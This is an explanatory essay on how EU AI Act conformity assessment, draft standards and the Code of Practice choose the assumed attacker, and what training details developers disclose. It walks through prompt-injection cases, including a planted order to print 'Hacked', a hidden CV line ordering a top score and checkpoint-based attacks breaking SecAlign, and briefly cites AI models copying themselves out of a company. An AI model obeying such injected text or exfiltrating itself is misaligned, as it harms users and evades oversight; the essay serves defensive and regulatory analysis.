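# Choosing the Attacker in AI Conformity Assessment, and Whether to Disclose Training Details

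## Conformity assessment, threat models and training recipes

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a product's maker or an outside body shows that the product meets legal requirements. The European Union has long used it for medical devices and other regulated goods, and its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends it to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of the Act's requirements concern resistance to attack. A test can show only that a system withstood the attacks tried on it, so the value of the result depends on who chose those attacks and what they assumed an attacker would know, including how the developer trained the model.

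The SecAlign defence illustrates the difficulty. It trains a language model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider has planted in a document the model is reading. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the defence, reported that the strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against undefended models but only 1% and 8% of the time after the training. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the same defence. A standard attack succeeded only 6% of the time on one of Meta's Llama 3 models, but success rose to as much as 96% when the tester was given copies of the model saved partway through the defensive training.

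Both tests used the same finished models, so passing the first showed only that one search method, starting from one conventional point, seldom found a working attack. It did not show how many working attacks existed.

### Who assesses what under the AI Act

The Act defines conformity assessment narrowly, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Article 3(20), quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page). Those requirements are Articles 8 to 15, the last of which covers robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as biometric identification or certain work in the administration of justice. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the product laws in Annex I.

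For most Annex III uses, the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) assesses itself under a procedure called internal control. Annex VI, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17. The provider also examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. No outsider takes part, so if the documentation records a prompt-injection test, the provider chose the attack, ran it and decided that the result was good enough.

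Annex VII requires assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the procedure covers the technical documentation and the quality management system, which stays under surveillance afterwards. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones (remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition) can currently use this route. According to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, their providers may choose between Annex VII and internal control if they have applied harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites them) or common specifications. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, notes that Annex VII is compulsory where neither is available. Late standards therefore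 push biometric systems towards outside assessment, while other Annex III systems stay with internal control regardless of whether standards are available.

AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The current wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. If the product law allows manufacturers to self-assess when they apply harmonised standards, they can still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements of Section 2. A high-risk classification does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If a system falls under both annexes, the product procedure applies. This arrangement no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must add matching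 requirements to the machinery rules.

The Omnibus also created a special case for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If the system needs third-party assessment and falls within the remit of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment. Notified bodies carry it out on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them. This part of the AI Office's remit excludes AI in regulated products, so the rule should mostly apply to biometric systems.

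None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council set them to begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms the December date and gives the date it replaced, 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. There is therefore no settled assessment practice under the Act that would show which attacker assessors will assume.

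General-purpose models, including large language models, undergo no conformity assessment in this legal sense. The definition applies to high-risk AI systems, and the Act's article on scope lists systems and models separately, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Providers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation under Annex XI and information for companies that build on the models under Annex XII. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists both requirements in its summary of the Act. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate and secure them. They can use a code of practice to show compliance, but the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

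The legal difference matters less for testing than one might expect, because when a provider reports that its model resisted attack, a reader has to know which attack was used and what the attacker knew. A language model can also enter conformity assessment indirectly, when somebody builds a high-risk system on top of it. The list of codes that will define what each notified body may assess already has an entry for generative systems, including those that run on general-purpose models.

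### What a threat model fixes

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because it sets the conditions under which the defence is supposed to hold. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowledge, which is what the attacker can see or find out, from capability, which is what the attacker can alter.

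The SecAlign tests illustrate these elements. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for outdoor activities that suit the weather, and the weather data contains an order to print the word "Hacked". The attacker's goal is to make the answer begin with that word. The attacker can write in the data but not in the user's request. The attacker's knowledge varies: the standard attack uses the finished model's parameters, and the stronger one also uses the saved copies.

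Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Suppose a developer says only that its model is "robust to prompt injection". The developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim's scope, so no experiment can disprove it. A critic can also read the claim literally and assume an attacker who rewrites the model's parameters, which makes the claim false without any testing.

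A formula makes the role of each element plainer. For an image classifier, Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case error as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct answer. $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and the condition $D(x,x')<\epsilon$ limits how far the attacker may change the input. $L$ represents the attacker's goal, and the limit represents the attacker's capability. The formula doesn't include the attacker's knowledge, because the worst input is equally bad whether or not anybody knows how to find it. But the maximum is usually intractable to compute, so a tester runs an attack and reports the worst input it finds, which may fall well short of the true worst. Knowledge of the model and its training improves this search. A tester with saved copies can therefore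 expose failures in the finished model, but the result doesn't show what an attacker without those copies would find.

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. A low rate can still mean a high risk, because attackers may try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, a measure that Yang and colleagues use for attacks that work across many prompts. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Random testing is also no substitute for a deliberate search. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random cases, so a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault.

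Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is normally the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the web page or email the model is handling. Both can use the same methods. For example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the standard attack in the SecAlign tests, began as a jailbreaking method. It uses the model's gradients to choose a string of odd-looking text that makes the output the attacker wants more likely.

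Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. Training details fit this scale poorly. SecAlign passed a test using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which needs the model's parameters, so that test was already white-box in the usual sense. The tester who broke the defence also knew the model's training history, which "white-box" does not usually cover. A test report that gives only the white-, grey- or black-box label therefore omits whether the tester had this knowledge.

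*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of access for an attacker who wants to change the model itself: slipping samples into its training data, editing its parameters, publishing a tampered add-on for others to install, and uploading data to a commercial fine-tuning service. A threat model for a language model has to state which of these it includes, because a test that varies only the prompt gives no information about them.

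### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, which they vary, repeat and combine. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection, which makes up most of the training data. Everything after pre-training is fine-tuning in the broad sense used by Li and colleagues, which includes any parameter update that adapts the model, whether it changes all the parameters or only a small added set.

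Instruction tuning uses example requests with good answers, so that the model answers a question when it might otherwise continue the text. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Safety fine-tuning uses any of these techniques to train the model to refuse requests or resist attacks. It may be a separate last stage or run through the others.

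The training recipe is the information that would let someone repeat the training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at some point during training.

| Stage | What the recipe contains | What a checkpoint is |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text sources and their mixture, model size, length and settings of training | A model that continues text but follows instructions unreliably |
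| Instruction tuning | The example requests and answers, and their order | A model partway to answering requests |
| Preference training | The answer pairs, who or what ranked them, the method of learning from them | A model that has taken on some of the preferences |
| Reinforcement learning | The tasks, the scoring rule, limits on how far the model may drift | A model between its old habits and the rewarded ones |
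| Safety fine-tuning | The harmful requests or planted instructions, and the responses that the developer wanted | A partly defended model |

The last row matters most for the SecAlign case. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks (2025)* worked with a chain of this kind. Meta pre-trained Llama-3-8B and fine-tuned it into an "Instruct" version. Two further models were trained from that version, one with supervised fine-tuning for a defence called StruQ and the other with preference training for SecAlign. Each released model in the chain is a public checkpoint of the whole process. Training also produces copies between one release and the next, which usually never leave the developer's machines.

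Knowing a model's training recipe is different from having its checkpoints, but someone with the recipe can use it to produce checkpoints of their own. Yang and colleagues replicated SecAlign's training on three open models, and anyone who runs the training can save as many checkpoints as they want. This is feasible for a short fine-tuning stage on a small model, but the recipe alone for pre-training a frontier model would be of little use to anyone without an enormous computing budget.

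### What the attacker knows and who is told

Deciding how much the attacker in a test is assumed to know is separate from deciding who receives the training details. A developer can give every checkpoint to its own testers and publish nothing, which is close to what Yang and colleagues recommend, since the developer already holds the checkpoints. A developer that publishes its whole recipe can still run and pass a test in which the attacker doesn't use it.

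Disclosure has four possible audiences: the assessor, the regulator, downstream developers and the public. The assessor judges the evidence, and its access to checkpoints determines which attacks it can run. Under internal control, the assessor is the developer's own staff, who already have the checkpoints. The regulator may never test the model but has to decide whether to believe the assessor. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Parliament and Council gave the Office the power to order access to a system and explanations of it. A downstream developer, who builds a product on another company's model, needs to know which attacks the supplier tried and whether further fine-tuning might undo the result. The public includes attackers as well as independent researchers who could check a developer's claims. Leaks and thefts aside, only publication changes what a real attacker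 knows.

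## How current rules and standards choose the attacker

European rules and standards take two main approaches to the attacker. Some list types of attack and leave the developer to decide who would carry them out, with what knowledge and for how long. Under a rule that names only prompt injection, for example, the developer has to decide whether to test a defence like SecAlign against an attacker who has only the finished parameters or one who also has checkpoints. Other rules and standards describe the attacker directly, by staff, time and money or by the skill of the people likely to misuse a model.

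### The list in Article 15(5)

Robustness in Article 15 of the AI Act concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, while cybersecurity concerns people who try to make the system fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of a changed output from natural ones, such as a shift in the data a system receives. A tester can check natural robustness by sampling the conditions in which the system will operate, but the result of a security test depends on who is searching for failures.

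The cybersecurity requirement itself is Article 15(5), which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces in full. High-risk systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

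- data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information such as training data or parameters
- model flaws, which are weaknesses that an attacker might use and not attacks in themselves

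The list fixes part of the attacker's capability, because most of its entries identify what the attacker can touch. It does not specify the attacker's knowledge, skill, budget or number of attempts. The entry on adversarial inputs covers both a person typing guesses into a chat window and an algorithm with access to every parameter and checkpoint, because either can find an input that makes a model err. A provider that tested SecAlign only with the standard attack would have covered this entry, and the wording would not require it to try the attack that uses checkpoints.

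The phrase "unauthorised third parties" narrows the range of attackers, but it is unclear by how much. Someone who breaks into the developer's servers plainly counts. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot is a less clear case, because they have permission to use it but not to make it do what its developer forbade. The natural reading covers that user too, since the article would otherwise leave out most of the people who can type into a system.

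The requirement also applies to the AI system as a whole. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* made this point while the Act was still a proposal. A provider can therefore address a weakness in the model by adding a safeguard around it, such as a filter on incoming documents, and test the two together. An attacker may know every detail of the model's training without knowing anything about the filter.

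Leaving so much open makes sense because the same article applies to biometric identification, migration management and the sorting of job applications, and an attacker who is realistic for one would be far-fetched for another. Article 15(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, gives the Commission a role in working out how to measure accuracy and robustness but doesn't name cybersecurity. Until a standard supplies more detail, a provider that assesses itself can choose a weak attacker and still address every entry on the list.

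### The steps in prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). The draft, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), went out for comment in May 2026. Its scope repeats the Act's list of attacks and describes the standard as providing objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal.

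A hiring system shows how its steps fit together. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe one that uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. Suppose an applicant hides a line in a CV that orders the model to award the top score. Going by the draft's headings and definitions, the provider of the hiring system would work through it roughly as follows:

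1. Circumstances (clause 6). The provider describes the system's context, its assets and the conditions in which it operates. Here, strangers supply the documents that the model reads.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7). The model may treat text in a CV as an instruction.
3. Threats (clause 8). An applicant could exploit this by planting an order in a CV, which the draft calls indirect prompt injection.
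4. Risks (clause 9). The provider combines the size of the harm, such as an unfair shortlist, with its probability, and decides whether to accept the risk.
5. Measures (clause 10). The provider chooses ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Training like SecAlign's would be preventive, and a scan for hidden text would detect.
6. Tests (clause 11). The provider identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and applies acceptance criteria.

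Clause 12 then covers documentation.

The attacker appears late in this sequence, in clause 11.5.4, "Attacker knowledge assumptions", which closes the part on adversarial testing and has the only heading in the draft's contents list that includes the word "attacker". The heading doesn't show whether the clause sets a level of knowledge or has the provider choose one and write it down, or whether it covers training at all. A fixed level would make two providers' results comparable. If the provider only has to state its assumption, an assessor could still see that the hiring company had tested against, for example, an applicant with no access to the model's parameters. The clause is short, since it starts on the same page, 38, as the two clauses before it and the one after.

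The parts on testing for poisoning, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model have no such heading. The assumptions may therefore apply only to attacks through the model's input, although knowledge of the training data would also help somebody trying to poison it. The provider's earlier estimate of the probability of an attack, in clause 9, also depends on what attackers know. For example, most applicants' attempts to guess the wording of a hidden instruction will probably fail, but if somebody posts a string that works on this model, every applicant can copy it.

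The hiring company didn't train the language model, so it may have neither the recipe nor the checkpoints. Punzi and colleagues explain that the company still bears final responsibility for compliance and depends on the model's developer for technical information. If the standard required a test against an attacker with checkpoints, the company would need help from a developer whose model doesn't undergo its own conformity assessment.

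Under the draft's third principle, a provider can replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if it can justify the substitution in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a field whose methods change every few months, and the draft's fourth principle acknowledges that no set of measures can rule out every attack. But a company could also use the exception to avoid the more expensive test, and under internal control its own staff would judge the justification.

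### What the draft's definitions add

The draft's definitions fill some of the gaps in Article 15(5). They cover direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives crafted input straight to the system, so an ordinary user who does this would be an attacker. They also cover indirect prompt injection, so the applicant with the doctored CV is an attacker under the draft, whatever "unauthorised" means in the Act.

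Other definitions in the draft fit language models less well. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation compared with a typical one, and its example is noise patterns that mislead image recognition. An instruction planted in a CV to award the top score is not a small perturbation in that sense, and neither is the long string of odd text that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces. The draft's wider definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, so a provider would do better to classify prompt injection as model evasion.

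The structure of clause 10 shows the same bias towards older kinds of model. The parts on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have separate headings for the five kinds of measure. The part on "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)" has only one heading, on page 35, and the next clause begins on page 36.

Training details appear in the definitions mainly as things to protect. A confidentiality attack can extract sensitive information about training data or model parameters. The definition of data poisoning covers the data for any fine-tuning stage, because the draft counts fine-tuning data as training data. The definition of model theft comes closest to grading an attacker's access. The draft adapts it from ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard that was also still a draft. Somebody can steal a model through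 direct access to the company's storage, or by repeatedly sending inputs and studying the outputs. The definition treats both as the same attack, although the second requires only a user account.

### How far the draft has come

The draft, prEN 18282, was late in reaching enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*, gives August 2025 as the due date for submission to enquiry. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, gives 15 July as the German deadline for comments. The catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply. The EU must still cite the standard in its Official Journal after that.

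The enquiry may have been the last chance to influence the first edition. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards. If members approve a standard at enquiry, the two bodies can skip the formal vote that normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the committee was also to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

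CEN and CENELEC defend the arrangement as temporary and point out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But if they use the shortcut for prEN 18282, anyone who objected to its assumptions about attacker knowledge would have to wait for a second edition, while providers relied on the first. They might not use the shortcut, though. A companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, went through a formal approval vote that closed in June 2026.

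### ETSI's baseline for all AI systems

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already published a standard, EN 304 223. National standards organisations voted for it before its publication on 15 January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). The standard applies to systems built on deep neural networks, including generative ones, whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. It sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life.

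Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) lists the risks behind the standard, including data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, and weaknesses that arise when training and deployment are complicated. These are again types of attack or weakness, not descriptions of an attacker. The list names indirect prompt injection, which a reader of Article 15(5) has to infer from more general wording.

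Without an assessment method, it is hard to judge whether a system meets a principle about secure development. techUK, the British technology trade association, reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that ETSI is developing a conformity assessment document, TS 104 216. That document could define the attacker more precisely, because an assessor needs to know how hard to try to break a system before passing it.

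### The Code's profile of a thief

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission released in July 2025, describes one attacker in numbers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

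Measure 6.1 requires the provider to define a "Security Goal" specifying the threat actors its security must withstand. The goal must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other actors the provider expects. The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by people roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They start with major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation.

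In the chapter, "including" introduces a minimum, so a provider can plan for stronger attackers but can't drop this one. Whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service depends on whether the provider expects one, given what its models can do now and will soon do.

The figures define the same adversary for different companies, which Article 15(5) does not. They also limit what that adversary could do with a stolen or published training recipe. If ten people worked for six months, they would have less than EUR 17,000 per person per month, including computing. That could pay for a short fine-tuning stage on a small model, but not for pre-training a frontier model.

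This profile sets how well the provider should guard the model against theft and intrusion. Appendix 4 lists the measures, such as encrypting stored parameters and keeping a register of every device that holds them. The attackers in the profile are experts in breaking into networks, and the Code doesn't apply their budget or skills to tests in which somebody tries to jailbreak the finished product. A provider's report that it meets its Security Goal therefore doesn't show how its model responds to a hostile prompt.

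The Code's definition of insider threats sets no budget or headcount. It covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out of the company. One of its examples is a senior member of the research team, who could know the whole training recipe. The Code treats this person as a possible thief or saboteur, and its safeguards include background checks, staff training and checks for tampering with training data. Its rules on testing don't single out a researcher who leaves the company knowing the recipe and later attacks the released model.

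Even so, the Security Goal affects what a misuse test should assume about the attacker. An unpublished checkpoint is a set of unreleased parameters, so the protections in Appendix 4.2 should cover it. If they work, most outsiders won't have the kind of checkpoints used to break SecAlign. The training recipe is less secure, because most of the appendix concerns parameters and someone can memorize a recipe and take it elsewhere.

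The security duties end once the provider makes a model's parameters public, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. In those cases, a tester has less reason to assume that an attacker can't get the checkpoints. The Code leaves it to the provider to make this connection between security and testing.

### The Code's rules for misuse tests

For misuse, the Code gives no figures for staff or money. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through methods such as prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Evaluators must use techniques that are at least state of the art and that at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario they are examining. For example, if a small group seeking help with a biological weapon could fine-tune the model or connect it to specialist software, the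 evaluators must be able to do so too. Otherwise they might conclude that the model is harmless because they failed to draw out what it can do.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of that pressure. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations of this robustness, and requires them to be more thorough the more the provider relies on the safeguards to judge the risk acceptable.

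The provider may take into account its release strategy, which determines much of what an attacker can do. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune it, so a safeguard that withstands only hostile prompts would be of little use for a downloadable model. If a company offers access only through its own servers and sells no fine-tuning service, outsiders are mostly limited to prompts unless they steal the model.

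The provider still decides who the misuse actors are. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the provider's judgement. The Code limits this freedom by requiring providers to cover four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of risk. But the drafters deliberately avoided the term "threat modelling", which has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and used "risk modelling" for describing how a harm might come about. A provider could describe the harm fully and say little about what the attacker knows.

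The phrase "state of the art" may matter more here than the rule about matching misuse actors. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. One could argue that a provider with a safeguard like SecAlign's now has to try the checkpoint attack that Yang and colleagues published. The provider could reply that the attack is realistic only for somebody with the checkpoints, which its misuse actors don't have. That reply has some force under Appendix 3.2, which mentions those actors, but less under Appendix 3.3, which requires state-of-the-art techniques for testing safeguards without tying them to any particular actor. Neither appendix mentions the training recipe. Appendix 3.4 lists relevant training data among the information that evaluators should receive where appropriate, but it treats the data as material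 for the test, not as something an attacker might know.

Independent evaluators must normally assess the model as well, so someone other than the provider can propose attacks. A provider may go without independent evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searches early but still can't appoint anyone qualified.

The provider also decides how much risk to accept, although CSET notes that it has to fix the criteria in advance. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for attackers getting around safeguards. A margin works only if the provider has some idea of how much worse a stronger attack would be. A provider that had seen only the 6% result for SecAlign would have had little reason to set a margin that allowed for 96%.

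The Code binds only the companies that sign it. CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so, including a different choice of attacker.

| Instrument | What it fixes about the attacker | What the developer chooses | Knowledge of training |
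|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | An unauthorised third party, and a list of attack types and weaknesses | Skill, effort, knowledge and number of attempts | Not mentioned |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Definitions of attacks, and an order of steps from circumstances to tests | Which attacks and risks are relevant, and alternative measures that it can justify | Clause 11.5.4 has the heading "Attacker knowledge assumptions" |
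| ETSI EN 304 223 | Threats to address, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection | How to apply the 13 principles to its own system | Complex training practices count as a source of weakness |
| Code of Practice, Security Goal | About ten professionals, several months, up to EUR 1 million and no prior access, plus insiders | Any further threat actors | Not specified, though an insider may have it |
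| Code of Practice, elicitation | Capabilities at least equal to those of relevant misuse actors, with state-of-the-art techniques | The risk scenarios, and so the misuse actors | Not mentioned as attacker knowledge |
| Code of Practice, tests of safeguards | Adversarial pressure, with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples | Breadth, depth and particular attacks, in light of the release strategy | Not mentioned, but "state of the art" could bring it in |

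## What developers must disclose about training, and to whom

An outsider needs some knowledge of how a developer trained a model to question the developer's choice of attacker in its tests. An assessor who doesn't know that a model went through a defensive fine-tuning stage has no reason to ask about the checkpoints from that stage. Under the AI Act and its Code of Practice, different audiences receive very different amounts of detail about training. The duties for high-risk systems have yet to begin, but those for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the latter duties from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties started.

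### The assessor of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what goes into it. The provider describes how it developed the system, including any pre-trained model it took from another company and how it modified that model. It also explains its main design choices and states what the system optimises for and the computing resources used. Where relevant, datasheets describe the training techniques and the data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it.

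If a provider had used SecAlign's training, an assessor should be able to learn from this documentation that a preference-training stage took place, what kind of examples it used and why the provider added it. Annex IV doesn't mention checkpoints or exact settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. An assessor who wanted to repeat the training would probably need more than the annex requires.

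The documentation must also include test logs and all test reports, with dates and signatures. A provider that tried the checkpoint attack and saw it succeed would therefore have to include that result, but one that ran only the standard attack would have nothing to add. The rule helps an assessor check the tests that took place, but it gives the provider little reason to try an attack whose result it might not want to disclose.

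Under internal control, no outsider routinely receives this file. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can investigate later and demand the system's source code. Under *Article 74*, it can do so only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted the tests and audits that the provider's data and documents allow or found them insufficient. Source code could include the training scripts, and with them the exact settings. But the provision refers to the code of the AI system, and a provider could argue that its training scripts aren't part of that code.

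A notified body has wider powers. Annex VII, in the European Commission's text, sets out what it can ask for:

1. Documents. The notified body examines the Annex IV documentation.
2. Data. Where relevant, and only as far as its tasks require, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. This access may be remote and subject to security safeguards.
3. More evidence. It may require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.
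4. The model. It gets access to "the training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, only if it needs them to assess conformity, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it has made a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

The third power is probably the most useful for an attack like the one on SecAlign. A notified body could tell the provider to attack its own checkpoints and report the result, so the provider wouldn't have to hand them over. It would be harder for the notified body to run the attack itself, because even the standard attack requires the model's parameters, which the body can get only after everything else has failed. It could begin with black-box tests, or work on site, since the provider must let it into the premises where it develops and tests the model.

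The phrase "training and trained models" is the closest any of these disclosure rules comes to mentioning checkpoints. A "trained model" is plainly the finished one. A "training model" might be a partly trained copy or a separate model the provider used during training, such as one that scores answers. If it means a partly trained copy, a notified body can obtain checkpoints as a last resort, but nobody has yet had reason to test this reading.

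Among Annex III systems, these powers can apply only to biometric ones. As first adopted, the Act also applied the rules on data, further tests and model access to AI in regulated products.

### The regulator of general-purpose models

Article 53, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires providers of general-purpose models to document how each model was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Its first section covers general-purpose models, and its second adds requirements for those with systemic risk, including details of adversarial testing and of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

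Providers can use the Code to meet both sections. A standard form covers the first section, and Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter covers the second, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). Providers of free and open-source models don't need to complete the form unless the model has systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* asks for a general description of the main training stages, the methods, the key design choices and what the model optimises for, in a recommended 400 words. It recommends another 200 words on how and why the provider made those choices. Separate entries cover how the provider obtained, selected and processed the data, including any models used to generate synthetic data.

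The form includes a sample answer that indicates the expected detail. The developer starts from random parameters and trains the model to predict the next word, passing once over a large collection of text and using a common optimisation method called Adam. The developer then trains the model on human preferences for ten passes. The answer includes the order of the stages and some settings, but anyone repeating the training would still need the data, the learning rate and other details. The AI Office would learn from a similar answer about SecAlign that a defensive stage existed. It could then ask what happened when somebody attacked the model with checkpoints from that stage, but it could not run the attack from the answer alone.

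National authorities receive the same descriptions as the AI Office, but with less precise numbers. For example, the AI Office gets the amount of training computation to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude.

The AI Office can request information beyond what is on the form if it needs it for its tasks. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it can request items on the form only as far as strictly necessary. The provider must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, but doesn't have to keep old copies of the model under this duty.

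A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model usually doesn't have to disclose any of this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Adding a defence like SecAlign's to an open model takes far less. A company could therefore download a model, add such a defence and release the result without filling in the form, though Annex IV would apply if it built a high-risk system on the model.

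Signatories of the Code that provide models with systemic risk must also give the AI Office a Model Report. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the report to describe, at a high level, how the provider developed the model, including the training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models (Measure 7.1). The report must also cover novel techniques that change the risks, and what the provider plans to use in further development over the next six months.

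Unlike the form, the report goes to the AI Office without a request. The provider must give access by the time it releases the model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require (Measure 7.7). The AI Office can let a provider acting in good faith delay the report by up to 15 business days. The provider must still send an interim report with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but this doesn't have to include the account of training, so the AI Office may not learn how the provider trained the model until about three weeks after release.

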